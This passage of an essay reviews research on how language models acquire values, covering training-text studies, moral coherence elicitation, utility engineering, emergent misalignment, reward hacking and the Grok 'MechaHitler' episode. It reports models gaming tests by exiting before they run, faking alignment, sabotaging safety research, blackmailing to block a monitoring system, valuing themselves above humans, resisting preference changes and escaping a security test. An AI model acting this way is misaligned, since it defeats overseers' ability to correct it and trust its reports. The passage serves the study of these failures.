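Several groups have changed the training text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, almost all of it from books. They measured the model's surprisal, or how improbable it rates a text, on descriptions of 2,344 historical events, some as recent as 2025. Surprisal was higher for events after 1913 than for earlier ones, while that of a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed fairly even across the centuries. TypewriterLM was trained with the usual objective, so the difference in the models' knowledge came mainly from their training text.

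Luo and colleagues didn't test values, but *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives a small example of models reproducing prejudice from their training text. The researchers trained models on Polish writing from before 1918 and gave two of them the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the period. The smaller model continued with a stock antisemitic figure, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a population study and made up contradictory counts of the Jewish population. When the larger model was given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, it wrote a birth notice. The continuations about Jews don't show concern for others, but because the prompt named a hostile topic, they show only that the models can produce such writing.

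Yakura and colleagues compared old and new models more directly, though they were studying people. They used Talkie, which was trained on English text from before 1930, and GPT-5.5, a modern model. Each model judged morally disputed situations as good, bad or neither, and 240 participants tried to predict their assigned model's verdicts. Most people believe that morals have declined. Participants assigned to Talkie held this belief less strongly afterwards than those assigned to GPT-5.5, which suggests that Talkie's verdicts didn't seem to them to come from a more moral age.

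The two models differ in size, ability and later training as well as in their training text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the text. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available pair of models differs only in cutoff date. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie could name the American president of 1936, so its training data must have included some text from after its cutoff.

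*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closest to the ideal experiment, but it varied a much smaller part of the training text, the documents about AI. On one set of test questions, a model trained on ordinary text gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs, roughly 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs instead lowered it to 9%, a much larger effect than removing existing discussion of AI.

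These tests covered how a model behaves as an AI, not its whole moral outlook. They are still strong evidence against crediting the objective for good conduct, because all the models were trained to predict the next word and only their training text differed. The researchers wrote no rule or reward for good conduct into that objective, but they did specify values by choosing the training examples.

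### Moral judgements without moral labels

A defender of emergence can accept that the values came from human writing and still claim that nobody has to teach them separately. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested this with four base models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used internal coherence maximisation, which has its own single objective. It has a model label a set of claims true or false, then searches for the labels that best predict one another without contradiction.

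Suppose a model has to label four claims about politeness. If the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, it might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three. The base-2 logarithms of the four probabilities then add up to about −0.6. With random labels, each probability might be only 0.5, and the total would be −4. Without any human labels, the search starts from a few random labels and keeps changing them, mostly in ways that raise the total.

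On 2,024 everyday moral claims, the method agreed with human judgements at least 81% of the time in all four models. It did better than chatbot versions of the models, even when the chatbots had seen many labelled examples. On a second benchmark, its success depended on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Model | Asked directly | After the coherence search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday right and wrong | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
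| Everyday right and wrong | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duty and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | About 58% | About 80% |
| Which of two events is more pleasant | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Which of two events is more pleasant | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether the models would affirm 38 human rights for 213 groups of people, such as nationalities and religions. The base models failed in 12.0% of cases, the chatbots in 9.9%, and the coherence method in 4.1%. All of them did better on statements that a group *should* have a right than on statements that the group has it. Part of that gap may not be prejudice, since a model could be accurate in denying that everyone now has a given right.

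The study shows that base models already contain a good deal of moral knowledge and that a search for coherence can bring it out. It doesn't show that coherence leads to the right morality, because the researchers scored answers by how well they agreed with people's. The second benchmark's short scenarios came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and its makers excluded ambiguous ones. The method is also known to work only for concepts that already stand out in the base model. A model trained only on the writings of slavery's defenders might produce equally coherent labels that permitted slavery, just as Gibbard's Caligula was perfectly coherent.

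### Preferences that become more consistent

Coherence can also appear without a search for it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a parrot or seeing AIs gain the right to own property, and made each model choose one. They drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and asked about each pair 20 times, swapping the order in half of them. They then tried to explain the answers by giving every outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

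P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. Suppose a model's utilities for a mug, a parrot and a parking fine are 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose the mug over the parrot 84% of the time, the parrot over the fine 84% of the time, and the mug over the fine 98% of the time. If the model made the first two choices at those rates but often chose the fine over the mug, its preferences wouldn't fit on one scale.

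The formula fitted larger and more capable models better. For GPT-4o, it predicted the preferred outcome in 92% of the pairs the researchers had held back, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

Nobody had written these scales, and some of the values in them were unwelcome. The models' trade-offs implied that they valued lives in some countries more than in others, although their answers to direct questions contradicted this. In some cases, a model valued itself above humans. Larger models were less willing to accept big changes to their preferences, but they also disliked gaining power by coercion.

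Larger models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because large models learn from much the same text, which is a simpler explanation than capable minds converging on moral truth. It would also explain why the models shared biases. Many of the models had been further trained as assistants, so the study doesn't show that their preferences came from next-word prediction alone.

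It is unclear how much these choices guide what models do. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, larger models more often picked the outcome with the highest utility. A small Llama model did so only 37% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues changed that model's preferences by specifying new ones. They trained it on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73% to 91%.

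### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a language model on one narrow task sometimes changes its character in general. Advocates of a single objective could hope to improve models this way, but the best-known examples are changes for the worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes, and the model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming.

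The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original researchers found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked afterwards for interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences. One was about being betrayed by a trusted person. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code completed it by writing about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun. The researchers reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs.

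They also found that the models learned to write insecure code before becoming broadly misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided the broader misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it robust across model families, sizes and training methods. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it by training one model on risky financial advice, and at first they could reverse it with only 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the quick recovery disappeared. The effect therefore occurs in some models, but researchers can easily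 misjudge its size or how hard it is to reverse if their experiments are careless.

Researchers don't agree on why the effects of such narrow training spread. The training may bring out a character the model had already learned from human writing, which includes many villains, rather than create a new one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes this view. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence that fits it. They recorded models' internal activity while the models processed the test questions, before any narrow training. From these recordings they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after the training, even when the recordings came from a model that had only learned to predict text.

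If this explanation is right, a narrow objective could in principle bring out a kind character instead. Whether it did would depend on what human writing associates with the trained behaviour, and the objective doesn't determine those associations. Better training text may not be enough to prevent the effect either. The persona paper reports that Tice and colleagues tried four mixes of training text and the effect appeared with all of them, including the mix that had initially produced the least misalignment.

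### When the only goal is to pass the test

Deliberately training a model on insecure code is unusual, but developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to score well on programming tests. A model can sometimes get a high score by cheating, which is called reward hacking. For example, it can write a program that exits before any test runs, so that no test fails.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models on programming tasks that allowed reward hacking. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to sabotage safety research, pretend to be aligned and reason about harmful goals. When the Anthropic researchers said in the training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still cheated but didn't develop the wider misalignment.

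Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so passing required cheating, and hinted at how to do it. Their evaluations included a chance to blackmail someone about to install a monitoring system and a chance to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse on these evaluations than models that hadn't. But when the instructions had called cheating acceptable, models that cheated behaved about as well as models that never learned to.

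This is strong evidence that an objective alone doesn't determine what values a model acquires. Both groups of models earned the same reward for the same tricks, but a short statement about what the tricks meant changed whether a model learned to pass these particular tests or to behave badly in general.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same idea beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults, and it came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than an ordinary cheating model, with overall misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, and models trained on them adopted those positions once they cheated. The researchers suggest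 that adding a new association is easier than removing an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. The model's stated opinion of cheating was a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to check a model's values by asking about them.

Telling models that cheating is acceptable may also be a less reliable remedy than it first appeared. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. Stopping training early might not help much here either, since misalignment in their models rose as soon as the cheating began.

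In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that several remedies leave misalignment that ordinary tests miss. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. On the usual questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked the same questions but told the model to write its answers in a Python template, the rate was 22.3%. Training a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct left a similar weakness.

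Statements that bad behaviour was acceptable had the same drawback, because similar instructions could later trigger misalignment, sometimes even when those instructions meant the opposite. Training the models on their own answers or on written reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Some of these models would have convinced most examiners that they had good values, but showed misalignment when asked to answer in a different format.

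### The training objective and the acquired goal

These results depend on the difference between the objective developers train on and the goal, if any, that the trained system pursues. Many different goals can fit the same rewarded behaviour, as *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* argued about curiosity.

Suppose developers want an AI that seeks the truth. They ask it 1,000 questions, and human graders give it a point for each answer they believe is true. The graders are right about 990 of the questions. An AI that always tells the truth earns 990 points, while an AI that says whatever the graders believe earns 1,000, so the training favours the second AI even though the developers wanted the first. The two AIs give the same answers to 990 questions, and on the other 10 the graders would think the truthful AI was mistaken.

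Better measurement would help, and Musk's plan to train AI against physical reality partly addresses this problem. But even a perfect test of truth would reward true answers whether an AI gave them because it cared about truth or because it wanted to score well. The two motives could lead to different behaviour once nobody was scoring it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare it with human eating habits, which led to healthy meals on the savannah but now lead people to eat biscuits.

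Grok's conduct in July 2025 shows how far a system can be from its maker's announced goal. xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Hetzner reported that Grok attacked Jews on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted most of the worst posts and said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. That meant adding a prohibition to a system Musk had hoped to keep free of programmed morality.

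Musk said the problem was that Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. According to the supplement, Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and xAI eventually had to instruct it not to look up what he, the company or Grok itself had said about controversial subjects. An agent trying to find out the truth would have little reason to treat its owner's opinions as the answer. Grok's behaviour looks more like that of the AI that says what its graders believe.

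The episode is therefore evidence against xAI's ability to make an AI truth-seeking, but not against Musk's claim that a truth-seeking AI would value people, because there is no sign that Grok was truth-seeking. For the same reason, a polite Grok wouldn't be evidence for the claim. OpenAI also got behaviour it hadn't intended when its models escaped from a security test in July 2026.

Musk concluded that the problem was in the underlying model, not just Grok's instructions, and proposed training new versions on text with the objectionable material removed. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would make an AI care about truth. It might well change how Grok behaves, since changing the training text about AI had a large effect on the models in *Alignment Pretraining*. But somebody at xAI would have to decide which text to remove, and Musk would again face his own question of whose morality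 to use.
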